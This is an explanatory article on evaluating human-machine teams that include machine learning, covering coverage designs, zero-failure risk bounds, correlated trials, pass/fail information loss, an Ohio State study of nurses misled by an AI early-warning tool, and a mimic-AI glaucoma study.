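# Testing human-machine teams that include machine learning, beyond counting successes and failures

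## What success counts leave out in testing a human-machine team

A human-machine team consists of one or more people and one or more machines that work on the same task. Pilots have shared control of aircraft with autopilots for decades. In many newer teams, the machine is a machine learning system, which is software that takes its behaviour from patterns in data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Radiologists, drivers, baggage screeners and military staff all work with such software. An organisation that means to depend on a human-machine team will normally test it first, and the simplest way to report the test is to count successes and failures. That count does not show which situations the test included or who took part, and both affect what can be concluded from it.

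### The joint system and its parts

Separate scores for the people and the machine are a poor guide to how they will perform together. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analysed seven sets of medical data in which doctors gave a diagnosis alone, saw the output of an AI system and then gave a final diagnosis. Radiologists who classified knee lesions on magnetic resonance scans were right 76 per cent of the time alone and 77 per cent with help from a simulated AI, which was right 80 per cent of the time by itself. Orthopaedists who looked for spinal fractures on X-rays scored 79 per cent alone and 88 per cent with help from a real AI tool, which scored 78 per cent by itself.

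The separate scores are almost the same in the two studies. Yet the knee radiologists would have scored higher by accepting every answer the machine gave, while the orthopaedists would have scored ten points lower. The team's score depends heavily on what doctors do when they disagree with the machine. In the knee study, when doctors kept their own view against the machine's, they were wrong more often than right.

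A test of the machine alone, or of the person alone, is a component test. The figures of 76 and 80 per cent for the knee scans are component results, and only the 77 per cent describes the joint system. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, would keep component tests, which are cheap and fast, but they argue that component tests and team tests measure different things. They reserve full tests with real participants for systems close to deployment. Finding participants, obtaining ethical approval and measuring human performance all take far more time and money than running a fixed set of questions through a model. Tests of joint systems therefore tend to be small, which is when a count of successes misleads most.

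Testers can measure both outcomes and processes. An outcome measure records the result of a task, either as pass or fail or on a graded scale, such as whether a diagnosis was correct or how many minutes it took. A process measure records how the result came about, such as where the radiologist looked, whether she followed the machine's advice, or what the machine detected. Some process measures reveal much more than others. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) points out that the most common one, the rate at which people accept a machine's suggestions, shows whether people take advice but not how they decide.

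Even a shallow process measure can reveal effects that don't show in the outcome. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports on an AI assistant for people who review default judgments, which are court rulings against a party who has not responded to a claim. Reviewers with the assistant generally did better than either unaided reviewers or the assistant alone. This result combined two opposite effects. Aided reviewers accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided reviewers got right, but they accepted more correct recommendations on points that unaided reviewers got wrong. A count of successes gives only the net effect, so a team with large gains and large losses can look the same as a team that the machine hardly affects.

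### Operating conditions and coverage

*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a guide for military testers from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit US research organisation, describes test design in four steps. Testers name the tasks the system is for, choose outcomes they can measure, identify the conditions likely to affect those outcomes, and then select test points that allow conclusions across the conditions. According to the guide, the purpose is to learn where a system performs better or worse, which a single verdict of adequate or inadequate cannot show.

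An operating condition is one combination of the circumstances that affect performance, such as weather, workload, case difficulty and operator experience. Developers of automated vehicles limit these circumstances with an operational design domain, a statement of the roads, weather and times of day the system is built for. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that nobody can list every situation that may arise within such limits. Coverage is the share of operating conditions, or of their combinations, that a set of tests includes.

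A test usually covers a tiny fraction of the possible operating conditions. Suppose a hospital is testing radiologists who work with an AI reader and chooses six factors to vary: image quality, difficulty of the case, experience of the radiologist, number of cases waiting, hours into the shift and make of scanner. With five levels for each factor, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 operating conditions. Sixty trials, each in a different condition, would cover 0.38 per cent of them. One trial in every condition, at ten minutes each, would take about 2,600 hours.

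Engineers have long relied on sparse tests because they could use their knowledge of causes to predict performance in untested conditions. Porter and colleagues give the example of aircraft, where a sound model of aerodynamics lets testers fly near the edges of the permitted range and infer that the aircraft is safe in between. Ordinary experience supports similar inferences about people. Wojton, Porter and colleagues (2019) observe in *Operational Testing of Systems with Autonomy* that anyone who has reached the age of 18 can be expected to walk on sand, snow and asphalt, since people have a general method of walking. Testers cannot assume the same of a machine. The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) likewise warns that opaque AI components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios.

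A few carefully chosen trials can still cover many conditions. Pairwise testing combines every level of each factor with every level of each other factor at least once, without trying every full combination. *Combinatorial Testing for Software Used in Metrology* (Kacker, Kuhn and colleagues, 2012) describes a case with nine factors and 172,800 full combinations in which 29 tests were enough to cover all the pairs.

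The hospital's six factors form 15 pairs, and each pair of factors has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of levels, which makes 375 pairs of levels to cover. Each trial sets all six factors and so covers 15 pairs of levels. Covering all 375 therefore takes at least 25 trials, and 25 are enough if no pair occurs twice. *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables* (Grömping, 2026) describes a construction that goes back to the mathematician R. C. Bose in 1938. When the number of levels q is a prime or a power of a prime, q² trials can cover every pair of levels for up to q + 1 factors. With q = 5, the construction covers six factors in 25 trials.

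The case for stopping at pairs rests on an investigation, described by Kacker and colleagues, of software failures in medical devices, a browser, a server and a NASA database system. Most failures came from a single factor or from two together, progressively fewer came from three or more, and none came from more than six. Those were faults in conventional software, and the mistakes of a tired radiologist with a new AI tool may not follow the same pattern. If a problem arises only when three factors coincide, the 25 trials will probably miss it, because they contain only a fifth of the 2,500 three-way combinations. Another construction that Grömping describes would cover all 2,500 in 125 trials. Neither kind of design helps with a factor that the testers left out, such as whether the radiologist has used a different AI tool before.

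Another weakness of the 25-trial design, which matters more for people than for software, is that each pair of levels occurs in only one trial. If the team fails when image quality is poor and the shift is nearly over, the testers cannot tell whether that pair caused the failure, whether one of the 14 other pairs in the trial did, or whether the same team would have succeeded on a second attempt. JMP, a maker of statistical software, explains that its tool for such designs concentrates on covering interactions because the tests are deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same result. Repeating such a test adds no information, but a joint system can give different results under the same conditions.

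A human-machine team's results vary for at least four reasons. People differ in skill and in how readily they accept advice. The same person also changes during a test, improving with practice and then tiring, so the order of the cases affects the score. Machine learning systems can give different outputs for the same inputs over several runs, which Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, list among the difficulties of testing. Developers also update the software. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes regular retraining and redeployment of models as a normal part of running them.

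Each source of variation needs a different method. Testers can recruit more people to learn how much people differ, shuffle the order of cases to separate the effects of practice and fatigue from those of difficulty, and repeat identical inputs to measure the machine's randomness. Updates are harder to deal with because the earlier results come from a version that is no longer in use. A tally of 57 successes in 60 trials doesn't show which of these sources contributed to the three failures.

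### What a clean record proves

Suppose the hospital runs 60 trials and the team makes no mistakes. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of 60 successes in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The usual upper bound on p is the value at which such a run would happen only one time in twenty. Setting (1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9 per cent. A team that fails about once in every 21 cases would therefore still have roughly a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect record in this test.

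Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a shortcut for the same calculation to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After n cases without an event, for n above 30, the upper 95 per cent limit on the risk is about 3/n. For 60 cases that is 5 per cent. Many more trials are needed to lower the limit much further. Lowering it to 1 per cent takes about 300 trials without a failure, and 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000.

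The bound is the most pessimistic figure consistent with the data, not a best guess, and statisticians have criticised its use as a default. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that a deliberately cautious figure can lead to worse decisions later, and that analysts should state what they already know about the risk and carry the whole range of uncertainty forward. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several such bounds, as they might for a chain of tasks. Both criticisms are strong where good prior knowledge exists, but there may be little of it for a new machine learning system with a new group of users. In that case, the simple bound at least shows how little 60 trials can rule out.

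The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If 54 of the hospital's 60 cases were routine and six were hard, the record for hard cases is six successes out of six, and the same calculation gives an upper bound of 39 per cent for them. A clinic that receives mostly hard cases could therefore have a failure rate far above 4.9 per cent, and this would still be consistent with the test result. Sampling conditions at random gives only partial protection. If a dangerous pair of levels occurs in one condition out of 25, sixty random draws would miss it about 9 per cent of the time, whereas the 25-trial pairwise design is certain to include it once. However, the pairwise design gives rare and common conditions equal weight, so its success rate does not estimate the rate in ordinary use.

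### Why people make trials dependent

The calculation for the clean record assumed that trials are independent, but trials that share an operator are not. A radiologist who distrusts the machine will distrust it in case after case, so testers learn less from her tenth case than from another radiologist's first.

Survey statisticians correct for correlated results with a quantity called the design effect. If each operator handles m cases, and the correlation between results from the same operator is ρ, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the number of independent trials that would carry the same information about the average. For example, 12 operators might handle ten cases each, with a correlation of 0.2, meaning that lasting differences between operators account for a fifth of the variation. The design effect is then 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8,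 so the 120 trials are equivalent to about 43 independent ones.

| Operators | Cases each | Trials | Design effect (ρ = 0.2) | Equivalent independent trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 120 | 2.8 | 43 |
| 24 | 5 | 120 | 1.8 | 67 |
| 120 | 1 | 120 | 1.0 | 120 |
| 12 | 50 | 600 | 10.8 | 56 |

Extra cases from the same people soon add little. Five times as many cases from the original 12 operators raise the equivalent number of independent trials only from 43 to 56, and no number of extra cases can raise it past 12 / 0.2 = 60. Doubling the number of operators while keeping the total number of trials the same raises it more. This is difficult for hospitals, which can add cases more easily than radiologists.

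Dependence between trials also weakens the evidence from a test with no failures. Without a correction, 120 trials with no failures would give an upper bound of about 2.5 per cent on the failure rate. With an effective sample size of 43, the bound is nearer 7 per cent. That second figure is rough, because the design effect was derived for averages and fits rare events less well. A test without failures also gives no information about how strongly failures cluster within operators, so the testers have to take the correlation from earlier studies or assume a value.

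Trials can be grouped by day as well as by operator. Mobility Engineering's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation*, a summary of work at the Institute for Defense Analyses, gives the example of a radar on an unmanned aircraft, tested on six days. The sea and the atmosphere differ from day to day, so errors within one day resemble each other, and an analyst who ignores this may draw wrong conclusions about the radar. A mixed-effects model accounts for this by estimating the variation between groups separately from the variation within them.

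People who test AI systems without human operators have begun to use related methods. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses mixed models to divide the variance in test results among its sources. The UK's AI Security Institute has developed a framework for results that fall into nested levels, such as repeated runs of a question within a subject area, on the grounds that conventional analysis can make a model look better or worse than it is. A team test has these levels, and its results are also grouped by operator. If every operator sees the same cases, one unusually easy case raises everyone's score.

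### What pass or fail scoring discards

Many outcomes can be measured on a scale, and testers lose that information when they record only a pass or a fail. Suppose a hospital requires each case to be read within ten minutes. One team finishes every case in about four minutes and another in about nine and a half. Both pass all 60 cases, although a slightly heavier workload would push the second team over the limit.

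Testers can calculate how much information they lose by recording only pass or fail if scores follow a normal distribution with a known standard deviation σ. Fisher information measures how precisely data can locate an unknown quantity. One graded score carries Fisher information of 1/σ² about the mean. If the testers record only whether the score fell above or below a cut placed at the mean, the information is 2/(πσ²), or about 0.64/σ². The cut discards about 36 per cent of the information, so 100 pass or fail results estimate the mean about as precisely as 64 graded scores.

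Pass/fail scoring loses the least information when the cut is at the mean, because it then splits the results evenly. For a cut z standard deviations from the mean, the fraction of information that remains is φ(z)² / [Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z))], where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at z and Φ is the area to its left. For a team that passes 95 per cent of the time, z is about 1.64 and only 22 per cent remains. Sixty such trials give testers about as much information about the average as 13 graded scores would. Teams that are nearly ready for use tend to pass most of their trials, so pass/fail scoring loses the most information when the decision to deploy is near.

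These percentages assume a normal distribution. Times to completion often have a long tail of slow cases, so the loss will differ for them. Some outcomes, such as whether a fracture is present, have no useful scale. A graded score also adds precision only for the conditions that the testers tried, not for the other 99.6 per cent.

### The case for counting outcomes alone

There are good reasons to count only outcomes. Patients want a correct diagnosis, regardless of where the radiologist looked. The National Academies describe operational testing, the stage before a system is cleared for field use, as a measure of whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with the system in its planned environment. On that view, a process measure matters only as far as it predicts the outcome, and some that look sensible predict it badly.

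Reliance, for example, is what a person does with the machine's output, and it is broadly appropriate when people follow good advice and reject bad advice. Campagner and colleagues show that a team can meet this standard and still do worse than its machine alone. Suppose a doctor and a machine disagree in 100 cases, with the machine right in 80 and the doctor in 20. The doctor accepts the machine's answer in 45 of the 80 cases where it is right and rejects it in 15 of the 20 where it is wrong. She does the right thing more often than not in both groups, which satisfies their definition of appropriate reliance, but the team gets 60 cases right when the machine alone would have got 80.

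A team can also rely poorly on advice and still score well. In one of their datasets, on the severity of ulcerative colitis, doctors who had started with a wrong answer rejected correct advice more often than they took it. The team still scored 84 per cent, against 83 for the doctors alone and 80 for the machine alone. A tester who failed that team for poor reliance would have rejected the option that scored highest, though only by a point.

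Attitudes are an even weaker guide. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, finds that users can express high trust in a system that agrees with them without any objective sign that they rely on it appropriately, and that researchers agree little on which measures to use. The DoD guidebook likewise calls the department's models and measures for teams of people and autonomous systems neither comprehensive nor mature. A test programme that spends its budget on eye trackers and questionnaires may run fewer trials and collect data that nobody knows how to interpret.

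Porter and colleagues want more attention to process, but they accept outcome measures as sufficient for one class of decisions, which they call procedural. In these, the machine has a fixed goal and chooses only its next step towards it. For example, testers can check whether an autopilot holds the set speed and altitude, and they learn little more by asking how it does so.

The argument for measuring only outcomes is strongest where trials are plentiful, the test conditions resemble those of use and the software stays the same. It weakens when somebody wants to make a claim about conditions outside the test. The National Academies call it a certainty that deployed models will meet conditions absent from their training data, and Porter and colleagues give an example of what may happen then. An automated car seems to detect the edge of the road perfectly. In many places the ground rises at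 the edge, at a kerb or a bank, and the car may have learned to respond to the rise. If so, it would pass every trial on such roads but drive off a cliff, where the ground falls away. More trials on roads with kerbs would add successes without revealing the fault. To find it, the testers would need either a road without a rise at its edge or some record of what the car was responding to, such as a log of its internal states.

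## Nurses with an AI early-warning tool, tested as cases grow harder and the AI errs

Testers can learn about untested conditions by making a test harder in steps and recording how quickly performance falls. Joint activity testing, a method from Ohio State University, does this with people and machines working together. Its developers, Morey and Rayo, write in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* that they designed it to help testers anticipate how a joint system will respond to scenarios outside the test. Such predictions are extrapolations from the pattern within the tested conditions.

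In 2025 the researchers published a study of nurses who used an AI tool to spot intensive-care patients in danger. They describe it for general readers in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The tool's good predictions helped the nurses considerably, but its bad predictions harmed their judgement even more.

### Brittleness and graceful extensibility

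The method grew out of the work of David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State who studies how organisations cope with surprises. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods (2018) calls a system brittle if its performance collapses soon after events push it past the range it can handle. He calls the opposite quality graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch beyond that range by finding new resources, responses and priorities. A hospital emergency department needs it after a disaster, when far more patients arrive than its normal routines allow for.

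The idea comes from materials testing. To find out how strong a metal bar is, an engineer loads it more and more heavily and records how far it stretches. Some metals stretch a long way before they break, while others snap with little warning. Two bars may carry an everyday load equally well, so the engineer can tell them apart only by using heavier loads.

In Woods's theory, the key measure is how much of a system's capacity current events have used up. He calls the point where none remains saturation. A nurse with four stable patients can handle an emergency, while a nurse already attending to three emergencies may be unable to respond to a fourth, even though both may have perfect records until then.

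Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and three colleagues turned the theory into a method of analysis in a 2020 conference paper, *Predicting Graceful Extensibility of Human-Machine Systems*. The paper dealt with extensibility plots, which graph a system's performance against the challenge it faces. By October 2021 the researchers had used the method in four domains, according to *Joint Activity Testing*, a notice from their laboratory, CSEL. Woods's term also spread beyond the university. DARPA's *EDGE* describes a completed programme in which the US military's research agency sought tools for designing and testing interfaces that let operators adapt to unexpected events.

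### How a joint activity test works

Testers begin by choosing a dimension of challenge, meaning something that makes the task harder as it increases. For nurses with an early-warning tool, it might be how gradually a patient gets worse, since a heart rate that creeps up over several hours is harder to notice than a sudden drop in oxygen. The testers then assemble cases at several levels of this dimension. Records of past patients work well because the testers already know which patients went on to have an emergency.

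They also vary the quality of the AI's output, and the set should include cases where it is good, mediocre and badly wrong. Participants work through the cases with the AI, and for comparison they or similar participants work through them without it. Otherwise the testers could not tell whether a poor result came from the tool or from a difficult patient.

The next step is to measure the joint system's performance at each level. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, a summary for possible commercial users, recommends measuring both accuracy and efficiency, because a team can often trade one for the other. Nurses may keep their accuracy on harder cases by spending longer on each one. Their accuracy would then stay flat until they ran out of time, but the rising time per case would show the strain much earlier.

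Finally, the testers plot performance against challenge in what the university calls a joint performance graph. The slope shows how quickly the team's performance falls as the challenge increases, and a sudden steepening suggests that the team is near its breaking point.

To see what the graph adds to an average, suppose two teams take a test with five levels of difficulty, and the testers record the percentage of cases each team gets right.

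| Level of difficulty | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 98 |
| 2 | 88 | 97 |
| 3 | 86 | 94 |
| 4 | 84 | 81 |
| 5 | 82 | 60 |
| Mean | 86 | 86 |

The two teams have the same mean score, and Team B does better on three of the five levels. A hospital that expected only easy cases would have good reason to choose Team B. But Team A loses two points with each increase in difficulty, while Team B loses 1, then 3, then 13, then 21. If the hospital thinks it may see cases harder than level 5, Team A looks much safer.

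How much safer Team A would be at level 6 depends on how the testers extrapolate the scores. Team A's steady decline points to a score of about 80. For Team B, a straight line fitted to all five scores gives 58, repeating the last drop gives 39, and a fitted quadratic curve gives 33. All three methods rank Team A first, so the ranking is better supported than any particular score for Team B.

The example also treats the scores as exact. Even in a large test of 500 independent cases per team, with 100 at each level, the standard error of Team A's slope would be about 1.1 points per level, so the testers could not be sure that the team was declining. Team B's fall from 94 to 60 would be clear, at about six times its standard error. Testers using this method can therefore detect a collapse inside the tested range much more easily than a gentle decline.

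### What happened when the predictions misled the nurses

In the study itself, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical cases from intensive care. The researchers compared four arrangements:

- no help from the AI;
- a percentage from the AI giving the likelihood that the patient would need emergency attention;
- a display of the patient's vital signs on which the AI had marked the relevant data;
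- the percentage and the marked display together.

Participants rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for emergencies and low concern for other cases. Participants did 53 to 67 per cent better with the AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading.

These percentages express the change in concern relative to how well participants told emergencies from non-emergencies without the AI. They are not the share of patients whom nurses misjudged, which could not exceed 100 per cent. Suppose, for illustration, that unaided nurses gave emergency patients an average rating of 7 and other patients an average of 3, a gap of four points. The gains would then be 2.1 to 2.7 points and the losses 3.8 to 4.8 points. A four-point loss would lower an emergency patient's rating from 7 to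 3, the average that unaided nurses gave to non-emergency patients.

The marked displays did little to prevent this. Adding them to the percentage did not significantly change the results, and on their own they had a similar but weaker effect in both directions. The same AI chose which vital signs to highlight, so when its prediction was wrong, the highlighting may have drawn nurses' attention to data that supported the mistake instead of helping them notice the conflict.

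Misleading predictions led the nurses to treat emergencies as non-emergencies, and the reverse, in cases they would otherwise have judged well. The size of the losses surprised the researchers because the nurses and the algorithm seemed to have complementary strengths. The algorithm did poorly on some cases that unaided nurses found easy, so one might expect the nurses to correct it there.

People and machines with complementary strengths sometimes do better together than either does alone. McCarthy's (2024) review of the field, *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, cites an experiment on predicting the properties of chemical compounds in which chemists were right about 66 per cent of the time, the machine about 72 per cent, and the two together about 76 per cent. The chemists' intuition guided which data the machine gathered, whereas the nurses received a finished prediction and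 had to decide what to make of it.

The researchers' further analyses suggest that participants did not reliably recognise when a prediction was right or wrong. They argue that the tool changed how nurses thought about the patient, and reject the idea that nurses stopped trying or deliberately left the decision to the AI. Ratings of concern alone cannot show which explanation is right, because a nurse who copied the prediction and one who reinterpreted the vital signs in light of it could give the same rating. Telling them apart requires measuring how much nurses relied on the AI in each decision.

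### Why an average would have hidden the losses

An average over all cases could easily have made the tool look beneficial. The midpoints of the two reported ranges are a gain of 60 per cent when the AI is right and a loss of 108 per cent when it misleads. If the AI misleads in a share m of cases, the average change is 60(1 − m) − 108m, which stays positive until m reaches 60/168, or about 36 per cent. A tool that seriously misled nurses about one patient in three would therefore still show a small average gain.

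The average also gives a point of improvement and a point of harm equal weight. Hospitals may give harm more weight, because overlooking an emergency does more harm than being slightly more worried about an obvious one does good. The last column of this table counts each point of harm five times, a weight chosen only for illustration.

| Share of misleading cases | Average change | Average with losses counted five times |
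|---|---|---|
| 5% | +52% | +30% |
| 10% | +43% | 0% |
| 20% | +26% | −60% |
| 40% | −7% | −180% |

With the heavier weight, the tool's gains and losses cancel out when only one case in ten is misleading. The reported gains and losses come from the two extremes, and most predictions in a hospital would lie somewhere between them, so these figures are not estimates for the real tool. But they show that a hospital needs to know how often the tool misleads. A test cannot measure that rate if the testers chose the cases to cover a wide range of AI performance, just as the pairwise design described earlier cannot estimate the success rate in ordinary use. Measuring it requires running the algorithm on a large, representative set of records, which is an inexpensive component test. The joint test then measures the size of the gain or loss.

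### Ten cases and twelve licensed nurses

The study had many participants but only ten cases. If each participant reviewed each case once, the researchers collected 4,620 reviews. These should give a precise estimate of how people respond to those ten patients, but a much less precise estimate of how they would respond to others. If lasting differences between cases in the tool's effect account for a fifth of the variation, the design effect, with cases in place of operators, makes the 4,620 reviews equivalent to about 50 independent ones. Adding nurses would not help, because the limit with ten cases is 10 / 0.2 = 50 independent reviews.

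The problem is worst at the ends of the range, where the results are most striking. With ten cases, only a few can be among the most misleading, and the AI's wrong prediction in one of them may have been unusually persuasive for reasons peculiar to that patient. The comparison with unaided nurses accounts for how hard each case was, but not for how convincing a particular wrong prediction was.

Some of the imbalance between gains and losses may also come from the rating scale. In the illustration above, where unaided nurses rate emergencies at 7, a perfect tool could raise the rating by at most three points, a gain of 75 per cent. A terrible tool could lower it by six points, a loss of 150 per cent. The imbalance grows when the AI fails on cases that nurses find easy, as it did here, because their unaided ratings are already close to ideal. The article's summary that AI makes people "slightly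 better… or much, much worse" may therefore partly reflect how well they did without it. The losses would still be alarming if they were no larger than the gains.

Fewer than 3 per cent of the participants were licensed nurses. Experienced staff might be quicker to dismiss a prediction that does not fit the patient. The researchers reply that, across studies, neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will benefit from its help or recover from its mistakes. That is a reasonable argument against assuming that experts are protected from the AI's errors, but this study could not test it well. A comparison of 12 nurses with 450 students would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it were large, about 0.8 standard deviations.

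Reading a record is also easier than working on a ward. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand because of circumstances its developers discovered only there. Nurses on a night shift have alarms, interruptions and other patients to deal with, so they may have less time to question a prediction. However, they can also examine the patient and ask a colleague, which nobody can do with a historical record.

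A single rating per case also leaves out recovery. A nurse who is wrongly reassured might realise the mistake ten minutes later, when the next readings arrive. The same report describes a method by Gorman and colleagues that tracks the human and machine parts of a system before, during and after a disturbance in a simulator. A similar design for nurses would show how long a misleading prediction continues to affect their judgement, which is especially important when a patient needs help within minutes.

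### Choosing the scale of challenge

A joint performance graph depends on how the testers order and space the cases. The difficulty of a patient's case has no natural unit, unlike the load on a metal bar. Suppose the gap between levels 4 and 5 in the earlier example was twice as large as the gaps between the other levels. Team B's last drop of 21 points would then be 10.5 points per step, less than the 13-point drop before it. Its decline would seem to be slowing, and the warning of a collapse would be much weaker, even though none of the scores had changed.

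Choosing how to order the cases is also a problem, because different cases are hard for people and for machines. If the researchers had ordered their ten cases by how difficult unaided nurses found them, the tool's worst effects might have appeared among the easy cases. The graph could then have shown aided nurses improving as the cases got harder. Ordering the cases by the quality of the AI's predictions makes the danger clear, but nurses on a ward cannot tell how good a prediction is until they learn what happened to the patient.

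The researchers recommend looking separately at cases where the AI excels, struggles and fails. Comparing these groups avoids part of the problem because it needs no unit of difficulty. It does need a rule for sorting the cases, and the testers should fix that rule before they see the results. Otherwise they could unintentionally arrange the cases so that performance falls smoothly.

Testing five levels of case difficulty with everything else held constant would also cover only five of the 15,625 operating conditions in the hospital example. A team that copes well with difficult cases at the start of a shift may not cope at the end. Testers could repeat the whole series under a second condition, such as heavy workload, to see whether the curve changes shape, but this would double the amount of testing.

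### Cost, and what to do with a bad result

The researchers accept that joint activity testing is slow and expensive compared with automated tests of an algorithm, and that it requires considerable planning and expertise. In 2025 they were developing software to help others create test cases and try out early prototypes, along with a step-by-step guide to simplified analysis. They say that every technology they tested had looked impressive on its own, which put organisations under pressure to deploy it. A joint test that prevents one bad purchase could easily pay for itself. The researchers call testing people and AI together the only reliable way at present to predict the effects of their collaboration. The nurse study supports the narrower point that testing the algorithm alone would have missed those effects.

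The researchers warn against relying on corrections to the algorithm for the kinds of case it fails in tests, because every test misses some weaknesses and a correction can introduce new ones. They would rather evaluations helped professionals recognise and recover from AI failures, including those nobody foresaw.

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers designers fourteen rules of thumb for what such help might look like. One is to show data in context. For example, a marathon runner's low resting heart rate may set off an alarm, but a display that includes the runner's normal rate shows that the alarm means little. Another is to match the display to the situation. Single numbers suit simple and predictable conditions, while complex and uncertain ones call for graphs that stay on the screen, so by this rule a percentage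 alone is a poor way to describe an intensive-care patient.

The evidence for these rules is still thin. Jalaeian and colleagues drew them from a review of 120 articles and revised them after feedback from two groups of practitioners, one of eight and one of thirteen. The practitioners judged whether the rules were clear and useful for evaluating a design, which does not establish that nurses with a better display would resist a wrong prediction. The disappointing result for the marked vital signs is a reason to doubt that they would. The researchers could test this by giving new participants the same ten cases with a redesigned display and comparing the losses.

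### Extending the curve beyond the test

Ohio State University says the method "enables predictions beyond test conditions" and identifies brittleness in rare but critical scenarios. To check this, someone has to extend a curve past the tested range, test the team at the next level and compare the result with the prediction. Neither the university's descriptions of the method nor the researchers' 2025 article reports such a comparison. McCarthy, who favours the approach, called the work promising but "not yet definitive". Two years earlier, the National Academies had concluded that methods for evaluating human-AI teams at or beyond the limits of the AI still needed development and validation.

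Team B shows how a prediction from easier levels could fail. Had the testers stopped at level 3, their scores would have been 98, 97 and 94. A straight line fitted to these gives 90 at level 5, and a curve that allows for the larger second drop gives 82. The actual score was 60. Team A's score declined gently over all five levels, but it too might drop sharply at level 6.

Woods gives another reason for caution when he argues that a system's limits are uncertain and keep changing, that people tend to be overconfident about where those limits are, and that the events that matter most surprise the people who modelled the system. A graph can show what happens as a known kind of difficulty increases, but it gives little information about other kinds, such as a software update that changes how the tool displays risk.

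Woods also describes three ways systems break down. A test with increasing challenge is best suited to only one of them, running out of capacity as problems pile up. In the second, groups work at cross-purposes, as when one hospital unit protects its own beds and leaves another overcrowded. A test of individual nurses cannot reveal this. In the third, people cling to an approach after the evidence contradicts it, which testers would see only if they followed a case over time.

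It is easier to defend the claim that the tests rank designs correctly than the claim that they predict an exact score at the next level. Testers often need to choose between two designs, and for that the ranking matters more. Even the ranking needs checking, though. The researchers say that each of their tests revealed significant vulnerabilities, so it is not yet clear whether the method can identify safe systems. The organisations involved used the results to decide whether to accept the technology, reject it or invest further in it. Later records from any that accepted it could help to answer that question.

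The same research group has proposed collecting such records through joint activity monitoring, which McCarthy describes. This method continues to measure a joint system after deployment without interfering with the work. A hospital could also run a simpler check before deployment, by withholding the results from the hardest level of its test until the analysts have predicted the scores from the easier levels. This requires no extra participants, and after a dozen such tests the analysts would have some idea of how far they can trust an extended curve.

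## Doctors given planted wrong advice, and how reliance is measured case by case

The nurses in the Ohio State study rated each patient only after seeing the AI's prediction, so their ratings could not show what they would have thought without it. Researchers studying doctors have addressed this problem by controlling the advice, including when it is wrong, and by asking for a judgement before and after the doctors see it.

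### Why testers replace the model with a mimic

A mimic AI shows advice that the testers prepared, as if it came from a working model. Testers use mimics mainly because a good model makes too few mistakes to study. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time makes only about six errors in 120 images, the same problem testers had with the nurse study's ten cases.

A model's real errors are also often on unclear images that doctors find hard too, so doctors' low scores on those images could come from the bad advice or from the images themselves. With a mimic, testers can show half the doctors right advice on an image and the other half wrong advice on the same image, so the image is equally hard for both groups.

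Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. If testers spread them evenly, many will fall on images that doctors find easy, where wrong advice stands out.

### Forty-five ophthalmologists and a mimic for glaucoma

Kashiwagi, Toyoura and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists’ judgments in glaucoma*, used a mimic to test 45 eye doctors, who were either specialists with at least five years' experience or trainees. The doctors had 30 seconds to grade each of 120 photographs of the back of the eye. Thirty photographs showed healthy eyes, and 30 each showed mild, moderate and severe glaucoma. At least a week later, the doctors graded the same photographs in a new order, this time with the mimic's grade on the screen.

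The researchers set the mimic to be wrong 30 per cent of the time, always by one grade. For example, it labelled some healthy eyes as mild glaucoma and some severe cases as moderate. The doctors graded 48.4 per cent of photographs correctly in the first round and 59.6 per cent in the second. Their second-round scores depended heavily on the advice.

| Doctors | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice | Gap in points |
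|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.9% | 47.9% | 16.0 |
| Trainees | 66.5% | 41.5% | 25.0 |
| Experts | 62.3% | 52.7% | 9.6 |

Most of the 16-point gap seems to come from the help of right advice rather than the harm of wrong advice, because the doctors' scores with wrong advice did not differ significantly from their first-round scores. This is the reverse of the result in the nurse study, probably because the eye doctors got fewer than half the photographs right on their own, which left more room for right advice to raise their scores and less room for wrong advice to lower them.

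The reported improvements imply that trainees scored about 45 per cent unaided and experts about 51 per cent. If the photographs with planted errors were typical, wrong advice lowered the trainees' scores by perhaps three percentage points and did not lower the experts' scores. With the mimic's help, both groups scored about 59 per cent overall. They would have scored 70 per cent by accepting its every answer.

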